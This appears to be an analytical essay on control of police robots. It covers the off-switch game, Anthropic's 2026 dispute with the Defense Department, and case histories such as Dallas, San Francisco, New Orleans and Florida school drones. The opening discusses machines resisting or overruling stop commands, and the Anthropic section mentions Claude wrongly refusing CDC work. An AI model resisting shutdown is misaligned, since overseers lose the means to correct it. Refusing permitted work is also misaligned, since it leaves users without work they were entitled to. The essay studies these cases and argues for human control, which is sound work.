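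The off-switch game shows why refusing an order to act differs from resisting an order to stop. If the robot declines to move the barrier, the outcome is the same as if it had switched itself off, with a value of 0. If it resists a stop, it acts without permission. A mistaken refusal forgoes a gain of 10, while a mistaken act causes a loss of 20. After a refusal, the commander can also send officers to move the barrier, and they can judge the order for themselves.

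It is difficult to make a machine accept being stopped through its goals alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave the same. At best, the machine became indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. For the patrol robot, engineers can use a circuit that cuts power to the wheels and the spray regardless of the software's goals. A software agent that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to cut off in this way.

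A rule against ever resisting a stop is a poor one if the wrong person can press the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The designers can keep the switch out of the child's reach and give it to a remote supervisor, so the car doesn't have to judge whether to obey the toddler. People decide in advance who may stop the car, and the car obeys every stop command from those people.

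A competent supervisor may still stop a machine at a bad moment, for example when the patrol robot is crossing a doorway during an evacuation. The robot could spend three seconds clearing the doorway before it stops. The hard part is deciding when to allow such a delay.

Suppose supervisors press the stop button 1,000 times. In five cases, an immediate stop would injure someone. In 20 others, the robot is about to injure someone, and only an immediate stop can prevent it. If the robot always waited three seconds before stopping, it would prevent five injuries and cause 20.

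The robot could instead delay only when its software predicted that an immediate stop would be dangerous. Suppose it recognised four of the five dangerous stops and wrongly delayed in 1% of the other cases. It would prevent four injuries and cause 0.2 injuries on average. But in the 20 urgent cases, the supervisor presses the button because the robot has misjudged the situation, so its prediction about the stop is likely to be wrong too. If it wrongly delayed in a quarter of these cases, it would cause five injuries and prevent four.

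The designers should therefore allow a delay only in situations that the robot can recognise easily, such as when its wheels are on the marked floor in front of an exit. The delay should have a fixed limit, and a second press should stop the robot at once. The button on the robot's body should always work immediately, because the person pressing it may be under a wheel.

Some stops will still cause harm. If the robot is keeping passengers out of a smoke-filled corridor and the supervisor stops it by mistake, people may walk into the smoke. The argument for accepting this risk is that a robot that can overrule a stop when it predicts harm correctly can also overrule one when it predicts wrongly, and then nobody can correct it. The argument is much weaker for a machine whose sudden stop would usually kill someone. An autonomous aircraft can't just stop in mid-air, so a stop command has to make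 it land or hand control to a pilot.

A commander could also use the stop command to hide misconduct, for example by stopping a robot that is filming an officer beating a prisoner. Engineers can prevent this by having the command cut power to the wheels and the spray but leave the camera and the log running.

With these limits, a commander can take robots out of service but can't make them take part in an unlawful act. If 200 robots refuse to spray a crowd, the commander can switch them all off, but then has to find officers willing to do the spraying.

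### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A manufacturer can also set limits that the user has no right to lift. In 2026, such limits led to a legal dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

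The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

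The department held that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military uses. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. The department also denied wanting the disputed uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On these accounts, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the final say.

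Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the supply-chain label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

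The usage policy was only a contract term. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and a trained model can refuse a request. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. Training may prevent misuse that a contract would only let the company complain or sue about afterwards, but it may also block legitimate work.

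The courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. On 27 August, the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had designated it without following the law. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

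On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerned its conduct rather than its motives. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the dissenting judge's disagreement about whether the company met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

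The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

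OpenAI says its own contracts with the department contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement from the company that lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among the prohibited uses. If the contracts say this, the department can accept some limits from a supplier. But the wording of the exceptions, and who interprets them, may matter more than the prohibitions themselves.

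The appeals court's worry about unexpected refusals would also apply to a police patrol robot. If officers rely on it to keep passengers out of a burning corridor and it refuses for an undisclosed reason, they could die. The police force needs the grounds for refusal in writing and should test them before the robot goes into service.

The manufacturer is unelected, however, and a police force that dislikes its limits can buy from another company. A manufacturer can also change its position on limits, as the American drone maker Skydio has. If the public wants a limit to last, the legislature can write it into law for all manufacturers and police forces.

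## Who controls police robots today, and who can lift the limits on them?

Most police robots are unarmed, and an officer or pilot usually steers them remotely. Limits on what they can carry and do come from city ordinances, police manuals, federal aviation law and manufacturers' promises. Some are much easier to lift than others. A city council must vote in public to amend an ordinance, but a police force can often rewrite its own manual without anyone else's approval.

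### What police robots do now

Police have used bomb-disposal robots for decades. An officer drives the robot by remote control, watches its video and works its arm. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey of the machines and the law by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, notes that software may help with tasks such as gripping an object or avoiding a collision, while the officer makes the decisions. Police also send these robots to look for people. In 2013, one lifted the tarp under which a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing was hiding. In 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker.

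Patrol robots act more on their own. Staff choose the area, and the robot drives round it, records video and reports events such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. Isaacs and colleagues write that some can patrol without any human supervision. In 2023, the New York police announced that a Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot with cameras, would patrol the Times Square subway station. They withdrew it early the next year. Like the hypothetical patrol robot, the K5 was assigned to a transport hub, but it carried no spray.

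First-responder drones are spreading fastest. Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018 to answer emergency calls. Operators in a control centre fly them and send video to the officers on their way. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* reports that nearly 60 Californian law enforcement agencies now have drone programmes. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that hundreds of American departments have cleared a necessary hurdle for starting a first-responder programme, though some may not be flying drones yet.

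Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, has described planned software that would analyse emergency calls and recommend sending an autonomous drone. As long as the software only recommends a flight, a person has to approve it. CalMatters also cites a February 2026 Berkeley study that found first-responder drones can shorten response times, but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or the overall use of force.

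Police in several countries have given robots minor enforcement work. Singapore tested robots that looked for people smoking in prohibited places, and Tunisian police used them to enforce a curfew during the pandemic. In Singh's *Humanoids in uniform*, an American police lieutenant describes humanoids in China that patrol public areas, help to recognise licence plates and answer questions, and police robots in Dubai that assist tourists and take complaints. Dubai aims to make a quarter of its security force robotic by 2030. Isaacs and colleagues observe that some enforcement robots work much like ordinary cameras that can move. Singh would give American humanoids only routine, low-risk tasks, such as taking reports in a station lobby.

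Armed robots are rare. Isaacs and colleagues mention police outside the United States who have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas or paintballs. The American company Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a firearm, but this doesn't show that any police force has bought it.

| Machine | Who usually controls it | What police do with it now | Rare, planned or only demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
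| Bomb-disposal robot | An officer, remotely | Inspects packages and buildings | Carrying explosives against a suspect |
| Patrol robot | Software, within an area that staff choose | Records video and reports events | Carrying a firearm |
| First-responder drone | A pilot, with help from software | Films a scene before officers arrive | Autonomous dispatch |
| Humanoid | Varies | Gives information and patrols, mainly in Asia | Use of force |

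The level of control over a police robot can change from one task to the next, so a rule that applies only to "autonomous" police robots would cover the same machine during some tasks but not others.

### Dallas in 2016

In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and wounded nine other people. After negotiations failed, the police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive charge that killed him. *Police can now legally use killer robots* (Har and Lauer, 2022) places him in an alcove of El Centro College, although some accounts mention a parking garage. No police department had killed a suspect with a robot before. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and many people praised the police chief for how he handled the standoff.

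Police in Maine have also used robots carrying explosives to end standoffs, but the charges were meant for buildings. In Dixmont in June 2018, they tried to knock down an outside wall of a house and brought down the roof instead. The man inside was shot twice after the explosion but survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit over the explosives. In April 2020, police blew the door off another home and shot the suspect dead when he came out and fired a gun.

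The Maine cases show how much a rule's effect depends on its wording. If a policy forbids using robots as a means of deadly force, a police department could argue that the policy doesn't cover an explosive charge meant for a wall, even with a person on the other side.

### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

Until 2022, San Francisco had neither approved nor prohibited the use of force by robots, according to Mission Local (2022). A new California law then required police forces to get their local governing body's approval for military-style equipment, including remotely controlled robots.

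Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy to ban robots from using force against anyone. The following week, the police crossed it out and replaced it with text that allowed robots to use deadly force when an imminent risk of death to officers or the public outweighed any other option. Peskin's committee unanimously accepted a version of this text.

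On 29 November, San Francisco's full Board of Supervisors approved the lethal use of police robots by eight votes to three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*, officers first had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise a robot to kill. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but wanted the option of explosives. They had a dozen working ground robots and had never used one to deliver an explosive.

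One supervisor said that state law required the board to approve the equipment. But the board could approve the robots and still forbid the police to kill with them. A week later, on 6 December, it voted unanimously to ban that use after public protests.

Sources disagree about whether the ban was temporary. In *Developing policies for cops using robots with lethal force*, Crowe (2022) called the ban temporary because the board had also sent the question back to a committee, which could have proposed lethal use again. 48 Hills (2024), a local news site, wrote that the 2022 vote still gave the police the right to use robots that kill.

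San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023), which took effect on 22 January 2023, contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The ban has no end date. In slides for the city's Police Commission that February, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) called it an "express prohibition" and counted 11 public hearings before the policy's final approval. The department still had the sentence on its website in May 2026. 48 Hills was therefore wrong in 2024, and the ban has lasted more than three years, although the board could vote to change it.

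The San Francisco Board of Supervisors reviews the policy every year. In July 2025, it authorised the police to keep using the equipment (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025), and it approved the next annual report in its *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026). That report, the San Francisco Police Department's *AB481 Military Equipment Annual Report 2025*, lists 17 robots and no violations. The department's own auditors checked for violations, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

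The ban is also narrow. It covers deadly force and appears in a section on ground robots. The same section lets officers use the robots during "criminal apprehensions" and "critical incidents", and doesn't expressly rule out using them to knock someone over or spray them. Such a use would still have to follow the department's general rules on force.

Drones come under a separate order. The San Francisco Police Department's draft *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) forbids using drones "as a force option", a ban that would cover Tasers and pepper spray as well as explosives. CalMatters reported that the Police Commission sent a drone policy to labour negotiations in October 2026, so the wording could still change before it takes effect.

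### Axon's Taser drone and the school pilots

In June 2022, a few months before San Francisco's vote, Axon, the company that makes the Taser, proposed a remotely piloted drone that would carry a Taser and respond to school shootings. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported that Axon's ethics board had voted against the project, and disclosed that one of its own staff sat on the board. Axon announced the drone anyway. Within days, it paused development, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

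The board could advise Axon but not stop it, and the company decides how long the pause lasts. Isaacs and colleagues write that Axon has made clear it is still considering the idea. Axon has since bought a company whose drones can carry a device that fires five blasts of 165 decibels each, louder than a handgun.

Another company, the Austin, Texas startup Campus Guardian Angel, has now put drones in a school, where it keeps them in boxes on the walls. When staff press an alert button, its pilots in Austin fly the drones towards the attacker, aiming to arrive within 15 seconds. The drones can distract the attacker with sirens and strobe lights or use a pepper irritant. If that fails, they can ram the attacker at 60 to 70 miles per hour, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

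*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, May 2026) reported that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test the system, with about $550,000 in grants from each state. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, with 39 drones in 13 boxes. WPTV's *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings* gave 1 August as the official start of Florida's programme. Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that in August workers were still completing the installation at all three Florida schools in the programme, including Deltona, and expected to finish by the autumn.

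*Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that by mid-October, remote pilots could launch the drones at Deltona, the first school to try them. The trial therefore did begin in autumn 2026, at least at Deltona, but this means only that the drones are ready to fly. When Blad wrote in May, nobody had deployed them in a real shooting, and the public demonstration at Deltona that month used a plastic dummy.

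The school drones are unusual because private pilots control them, rather than police or software. The pilots work from more than 1,000 miles away and decide where to fly and when to strike. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says that most mass shootings are over in two minutes. Waiting for a police officer to approve each strike could therefore lead to more deaths. Without that approval step, though, no officer has a chance to correct a pilot who has mistaken a fleeing student for the attacker.

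The distance between pilot and drone adds a technical risk. A drone at 60 miles per hour covers about 27 metres in a second. If the video and the pilot's command together took a tenth of a second to travel between Florida and Texas, the drone would fly another 2.7 metres, possibly the width of a school corridor, before a command to turn away reached it. A safety case would need measurements of this delay on a busy network and of how fast the pilots actually fly indoors.

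### One clause in New Orleans

New Orleans shows how easily a ban can turn into a permission. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* compares three versions of the police department's drone manual:

| Date of the manual | Weapons on drones | Who can permit them under the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Forbidden | Nobody |
| 21 June 2026 | Allowed with written approval | The superintendent, who heads the department |
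| 1 July 2026 | Forbidden, along with hazardous materials | Nobody |

While the manual was changing, the department was asking the city council for money to expand its drone programme in the French Quarter, the city's historic centre. On 16 April, a councillor had asked whether any of the drones there carried weapons, and a police captain said no. On 24 June, three days after the date on the permissive manual, the council voted four to three to spend $250,000 on the expansion. The department told the council that these drones would not be armed.

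Around the same time, the new manual was on the department's website. A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the change and says it began calling council members. On 30 June, the version dated 1 July replaced that text. It isn't clear whether any council member knew about the weapons clause before the vote. If one of the four supporters had read it and changed sides, the request would have failed.

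The department said the earlier text was a draft that it had presented for review before adopting the current policy. It also said it does not arm drones and will not. It didn't answer 404 Media's follow-up questions about how or why the draft had been published.

The department may be right that the clause was a draft. It was online for nine days at most, if the date on the manual is right, and there is no evidence that anyone armed a drone or asked the superintendent to approve a weapon. But the 2024 manual had a complete ban, so somebody must have added the exception, and the department has not said who or why. Drafts also normally carry a label so that officers who find them on the department's website don't follow them.

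Whatever its status, the clause is a good example of how an exception works. Let *W* mean that a drone carries a weapon, and *A* that the superintendent has approved this in writing. With □ for "at every moment", as in temporal logic, the two rules are:

- The 2024 ban: □ ¬*W*
- The June clause: □ (*W* → *A*)

A flat ban makes every armed drone a violation, but if the superintendent can authorise exceptions in writing, only those without a signed authorisation break the rule. If a single letter could cover the whole fleet, the superintendent could arm every drone in the city and the department would still be following its manual. An auditor checking for compliance would look for the signed letter rather than check whether the drones were armed.

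Written approval has some value because it leaves a record and identifies one person who has to answer for the decision. But the superintendent also commands the officers who would ask for the weapon, and answers for the department when somebody complains about its use of force. The manual would have needed safeguards built into the approval, such as a second approver from outside the department, a time limit and a notice to the public.

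The current ban also has a weakness: whoever can rewrite the manual can change its rule that nobody can approve a weapon. In June, a permissive text appeared on the website without a council vote, and this could happen again. The ban came back within days because outsiders saw the text and complained. A council that wanted more certainty could pass the ban as an ordinance or make it a condition of the next drone budget.

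### City councils in California

California's law on military equipment, AB 481, makes it harder to make a change of this kind quietly. A police force's governing body, usually the city council for a city force, must adopt a policy by ordinance before the force seeks funds for listed equipment, acquires it or uses it. The police must report on the equipment every year, and the council can then decide whether to renew the policy. If the council's policy forbids arming a robot, the police chief can't lawfully do so by signing a letter.

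The law leaves the decision to councils. San Francisco allowed lethal robots and banned them a week later under the same statute. After a public backlash, the Oakland police dropped a proposal to arm robots with shotguns but still planned to fit them with pepper spray.

Many councils may not have decided whether police can use armed robots. More than 500 police and sheriff's departments had to get policies approved. John Lindsay-Poland, who monitored the process for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, told Har and Lauer that many of the approved policies were vague about armed robots. Some departments might presume that they may do anything their policy doesn't mention. A council can prevent this by listing what robots may do and forbidding everything else, so that any unforeseen use requires a new vote.

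A council's control over funding is another check, as the close vote in New Orleans shows, but private donors can weaken it. CalMatters reports that a cryptocurrency billionaire gave the San Francisco police $9.4 million in 2025 for drones and surveillance systems. The police still need an approved policy for the equipment, but the city has less chance to object to the cost.

Courts can also impose limits when a policy is missing. Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, began flying drones in 2019 to look for breaches of local codes. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, found that the drones had made hundreds of searches over private homes and yards without warrants or a published policy, and it sued in 2025. In a settlement in September 2026, seven years after the programme began, the county promised to get a warrant or the owner's consent before such inspections of homes.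 A lawsuit after a robot injures someone might be just as slow.

### The federal ban on armed drones

Federal law prohibits drones that carry a "dangerous weapon". Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that he didn't see how the police could arm drones legally. The New Orleans superintendent could have lifted the department's own ban with a signature, but not the federal one.

The federal ban, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of a law on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also has an exception. The ban applies "unless authorized by the Administrator", who heads the FAA. One official can therefore permit what the law otherwise forbids, much as in the June manual, but the administrator works outside the police force that wants the weapon.

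The FAA has relaxed other drone rules when the police wanted more freedom. Pilots used to have to keep their drones in sight, but Guariglia says the police are now phasing this out or getting exemptions. An exemption to fly drones out of sight is much less serious than one to arm them, but today's drone programmes would be hard to run without it.

The ban also leaves gaps. The law defines a dangerous weapon by its capacity to cause death or serious injury, so a police force might argue that pepper spray doesn't count. The FAA regulates outdoor airspace, so its rules largely don't apply to a drone that stays inside a school. They don't apply at all to ground robots, such as the one in Dallas.

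Neither San Francisco's ordinance nor the federal law covers a ground robot with pepper spray, because the ordinance limits only deadly force by ground robots and the federal law applies only to drones. The federal law may not cover weaker weapons even on drones. EFF therefore wants cities to ban police robots and drones from physically harming people, including with Tasers, rubber bullets or ramming, and to stop buying armed ones.

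### Skydio's pledge

Manufacturers can refuse to arm their products and later reverse that decision. In 2020, Skydio wrote that it would not put weapons on its drones and would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company now supplies many police forces, including those in New Orleans, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

On 15 June 2026, Bry retreated from this position in an interview on the podcast *Decoder*. He said some of the company's earlier statements had led people to believe, for example, that it would prevent the military from arming its drones. "It's not our place to tell them what they can and can't do," he said, adding that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. He also argued that companies that try to draw bright moral lines usually end up on the wrong side of them.

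The interviewer had asked about the military, and Bry did not announce an armed police drone. EFF reads his answer as a sign that Skydio won't restrict any customer. That goes further than what he said, although his reasoning would apply equally to police officers, who also risk their lives. Bry's argument has some force, since voters can't remove a drone company's chief executive and may not share his morals. But it works only if elected officials set the limits instead, and in much of the United States they haven't.

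In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, whose robot dog several police forces use, and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. A customer can still tape something dangerous to a robot, as the Dallas police did. A company could make its pledge harder to break by writing it into sales contracts and refusing to repair or update any robot that the buyer has armed.

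The limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Who can lift it | Does an elected body have to vote? |
|---|---|---|
| No deadly force by San Francisco's ground robots | The Board of Supervisors | Yes |
| No weapons on New Orleans police drones | The police department | No |
| No dangerous weapons on drones outdoors | The FAA's administrator, by exception, or Congress | Only to repeal the ban |
| Skydio's 2020 pledge | Skydio | No |

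In two of the four cases, the organisation that promised to keep the limit can also remove it. An assessor should give such a limit little weight in a safety case that has to last for years. A ban in a police manual may match today's practice, but it can't support a claim about what the robot will carry under the next superintendent.

### The UN conference on autonomous weapons

International law might set a limit that no police force or company could lift, but a week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to start negotiating one by the end of 2026.

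The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to keep working on an instrument for autonomous weapons, within the framework of international humanitarian law, and expect a report from government experts in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the eventual rules could be binding or optional. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, so any country can block one. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

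Even a strong treaty would probably not settle what the police may do at home. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and the convention excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, where police would be most likely to use an armed robot. Human-rights law and each country's own laws govern policing.

Police can therefore lawfully use some weapons that are illegal in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans soldiers from using tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it to control riots. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make the same distinction. If it instead banned anyone from making or owning such weapons, as the 1997 treaty on landmines does, police forces could not lawfully have them either. The decision in Geneva makes such a ban less likely, because it ties the instrument to the law of armed conflict.

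The treaty would also cover weapons that are both lethal and autonomous, and police robots are seldom either. In Dallas, an officer detonated the charge. In the Florida school, pilots fly the drones and choose whom to strike. The hypothetical patrol robot can't spray anyone until a supervisor approves, and its spray isn't meant to kill. All three could remain lawful under a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and a city that wanted to forbid them would still have to pass its own law.

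## Would rules and human control make it safe for police robots to use force?

Supporters of armed police robots usually promise that a person will decide when the robot uses force, or that the robot will follow strict rules. Even with both safeguards, police could hurt the wrong people, because an operator can misjudge a threat on a screen and someone can relax the rules. But armed robots might also save lives by letting officers end a standoff without shooting anyone.

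### The case for arming robots

Police in San Francisco and Oakland have asked for armed robots, and Axon has proposed a drone with a Taser. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against weaponised robots that both chambers of the state legislature had passed unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that he vetoed it on the grounds that police sometimes need remotely operated robots for "less-lethal force".

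Officers can often justify force because a suspect threatens them. Isaacs and colleagues' best argument is that a robot has no life to defend, so firing at a police robot would hardly justify force against the shooter. They also argue that robots let police hold their fire in ambiguous situations, citing the ethicists Peter Olsthoorn and Lambèr Royakkers. They cite the legal scholar Ric Simmons and an article about the Taser's inventor to argue that fear and stress impair an officer's judgement, so people may decide better from a distance.

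Suppose a man with a knife has locked himself in a ticket office at the transport hub. If officers break down the door and he runs at them, they may shoot him. If a robot goes in first, he can attack it without endangering anyone, while a negotiator keeps talking to him through its loudspeaker. The robot could also carry a weaker weapon, such as a Taser. Tasers work only at short range, so officers facing an armed person often can't use one safely, but a robot can get close.

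Designers can give a robot stricter limits than an officer has. Software can lock the robot's weapon until a supervisor approves, whereas an officer can draw a pistol within seconds. The robot can also record video and every command, so a court needn't rely on the memories of frightened people.

### Would police use force more often?

Stanley (2022), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that police will inevitably overuse tools that let them apply force remotely and without risk to themselves. Danger can restrain officers, because someone who might get hurt has a good reason to keep talking or wait for help.

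Isaacs and colleagues add that operators may be more willing to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them, and quote a military drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. When several people share a decision, each may also feel less responsible for it. But a group in a quiet control room may be calmer than one officer in a corridor. Isaacs and colleagues say this needs more study. Distance could easily reduce both an officer's fear and their sympathy, so its effect on how much force they use is hard to predict.

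Weaker weapons may make overuse more likely. In 2016, the ACLU warned that police would see less at stake with Tasers and tear gas, and might use them in confusing situations such as riots. At the time, it accepted that killing someone with a remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations. By 2022, Stanley was calling for a ban on all robotic force, including pushing.

Both sides could be right about the same city. Suppose its police shoot ten people a year and five of them die. Armed robots replace half of the shootings with pepper spray, which prevents 2.5 deaths a year if nobody dies from the spray in those cases. But police also use the robots to spray people in 500 encounters a year where an officer would have waited or talked. If one in 50 of these people is seriously injured and one in 1,000 dies, that adds ten serious injuries and 0.5 deaths. The city saves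 two lives a year but uses force against 500 more people. Counting only deaths would miss this increase, so an assessor should also ask how often the robots used any force.

### What an operator can see

Someone controlling a robot through a screen lacks the all-round view, hearing and intuition of an officer at the scene. The ACLU expects this to lead police to use force against the wrong people, especially when the radio link is poor. EFF argued in 2021 that an officer at the scene generally also has better information about chances to calm the situation.

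But a camera can also help correct a mistake. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista about a man waving a gun. A police drone operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The drone was unarmed and officers still responded, so the case is better evidence for sending a camera ahead of officers than for arming the drone.

The objection is weaker when the operator is round the corner and can talk to colleagues who see the suspect directly. It is much stronger for pilots in another state, like those who fly the Florida school drones. In June 2026, EFF raised the further problem that a school shooter might fire at one of those drones and hit students fleeing behind it. EFF added that demonstrations against stationary dummies don't show whether pilots could see what was behind the drone.

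### From emergencies to ordinary policing

Critics also expect police to start using armed robots in less serious cases. EFF compares the robots with "Stingrays", phone-tracking devices developed for foreign battlefields. American police adopted Stingrays in the name of fighting terrorism and later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Cal Poly professor Patrick Lin points out that military drones began as unarmed reconnaissance aircraft (*A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, an article on council member Ben Kallos's website).

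A city could reply that its law will permit armed robots only against threats such as a gunman who is still shooting. Lethal use has been slow to spread. American police have not used a robot for lethal force since Dallas police did in 2016, according to Policing Project's *Force*, part of a proposed set of rules from a centre at New York University's law school.

Police have also used robots to apply weaker force. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. Governing reports that when he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. A law that only banned weapons on robots would have stopped the gas but might not have stopped the police from pinning him with the robot.

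Legislators can also loosen a proposed limit before it becomes law. Techdirt's *Bill That Was Supposed To Limit Police Drone Activity Changed By Lobbyist* (2015) describes a North Dakota bill to require warrants for police drones. A state committee let a lobbyist for a police association amend it, and the new version allowed armed drones.

### Failures, intruders and blame

Robots can fail even when everyone follows the rules. In 2011, a San Francisco police robot dropped some old grenades and ran over them, though none exploded. Hackers could also take control of a robot, as EFF notes they have already done with police surveillance cameras. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that Chinese manufacturers could build hidden access into robots. Lawmakers say companies are already marketing these robots to police.

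Supporters can reply that guns also misfire and get stolen. Safety tests and separate keys would reduce the risks from robots. But a stolen credential might give an intruder control of a whole fleet rather than a single weapon.

It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. If an autonomous robot injures someone, EFF expects the police and the manufacturer to blame each other, and the manufacturer might withhold its software as a trade secret. A reliable log would help by recording who approved the force and who last changed the rules. This could be more than investigators learn after an ordinary shooting without cameras.

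A victim may still lose in court. American police have "qualified immunity", which protects them from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after officers released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not do this to someone lying down, but the court didn't think it covered someone sitting. Robots will keep producing new situations, so even a complete recording may not be enough for a victim to win. Isaacs and colleagues therefore propose a way to compensate victims outside the courts.

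Criminal charges are rare too. Stanley writes that more than 98% of police shootings since 2013 have not led to charges. Many of those shootings may have been lawful, so the figure doesn't show how many officers escaped punishment they deserved.

### Promises about remote-controlled robots

When an officer steers the robot and fires its weapon, the requirement that a human decide is always met. Nobody can waive it without changing the machine, but it was also met in Dallas, and a city can't use it to judge whether the officer will decide well. Additional safeguards, such as a second approver or a limit on distance, matter more. If the duty commander can waive these and only the police hold the log, people outside the force may never know about the waiver. The officer and the commander should both answer for the decision, although immunity may protect them.

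When a police robot is said to follow strict rules, this mostly means that its operator is supposed to follow them. A robot under remote control usually can't tell whether someone's life is in danger. A police chief may be able to rewrite the rules in the department's manual, as the New Orleans drone manual showed. The public will know about the change only if the department publishes it or somebody leaks it.

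The rules for robots also need to differ from those for officers. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain police from rules that give them extra powers. A warrant requirement should cover robots, because an unlawful search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out. But American officers may sometimes pat down a suspect for weapons to protect themselves, and a robot doesn't need that protection. Many use-of-force policies also assume that an officer is on the scene and may be afraid. A police force that applied its existing policy to robots would give their operators leeway meant for people in danger.

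### Promises about autonomous robots

If the robot can pick a target and fire by itself, the requirement for human approval is only a software setting, which the manufacturer or owner may be able to turn off. The robot would look the same afterwards, so an inspector would have to examine its software or an independently held log. Whoever changed the setting should be held responsible for the result, but the police might blame the supervisor on duty instead.

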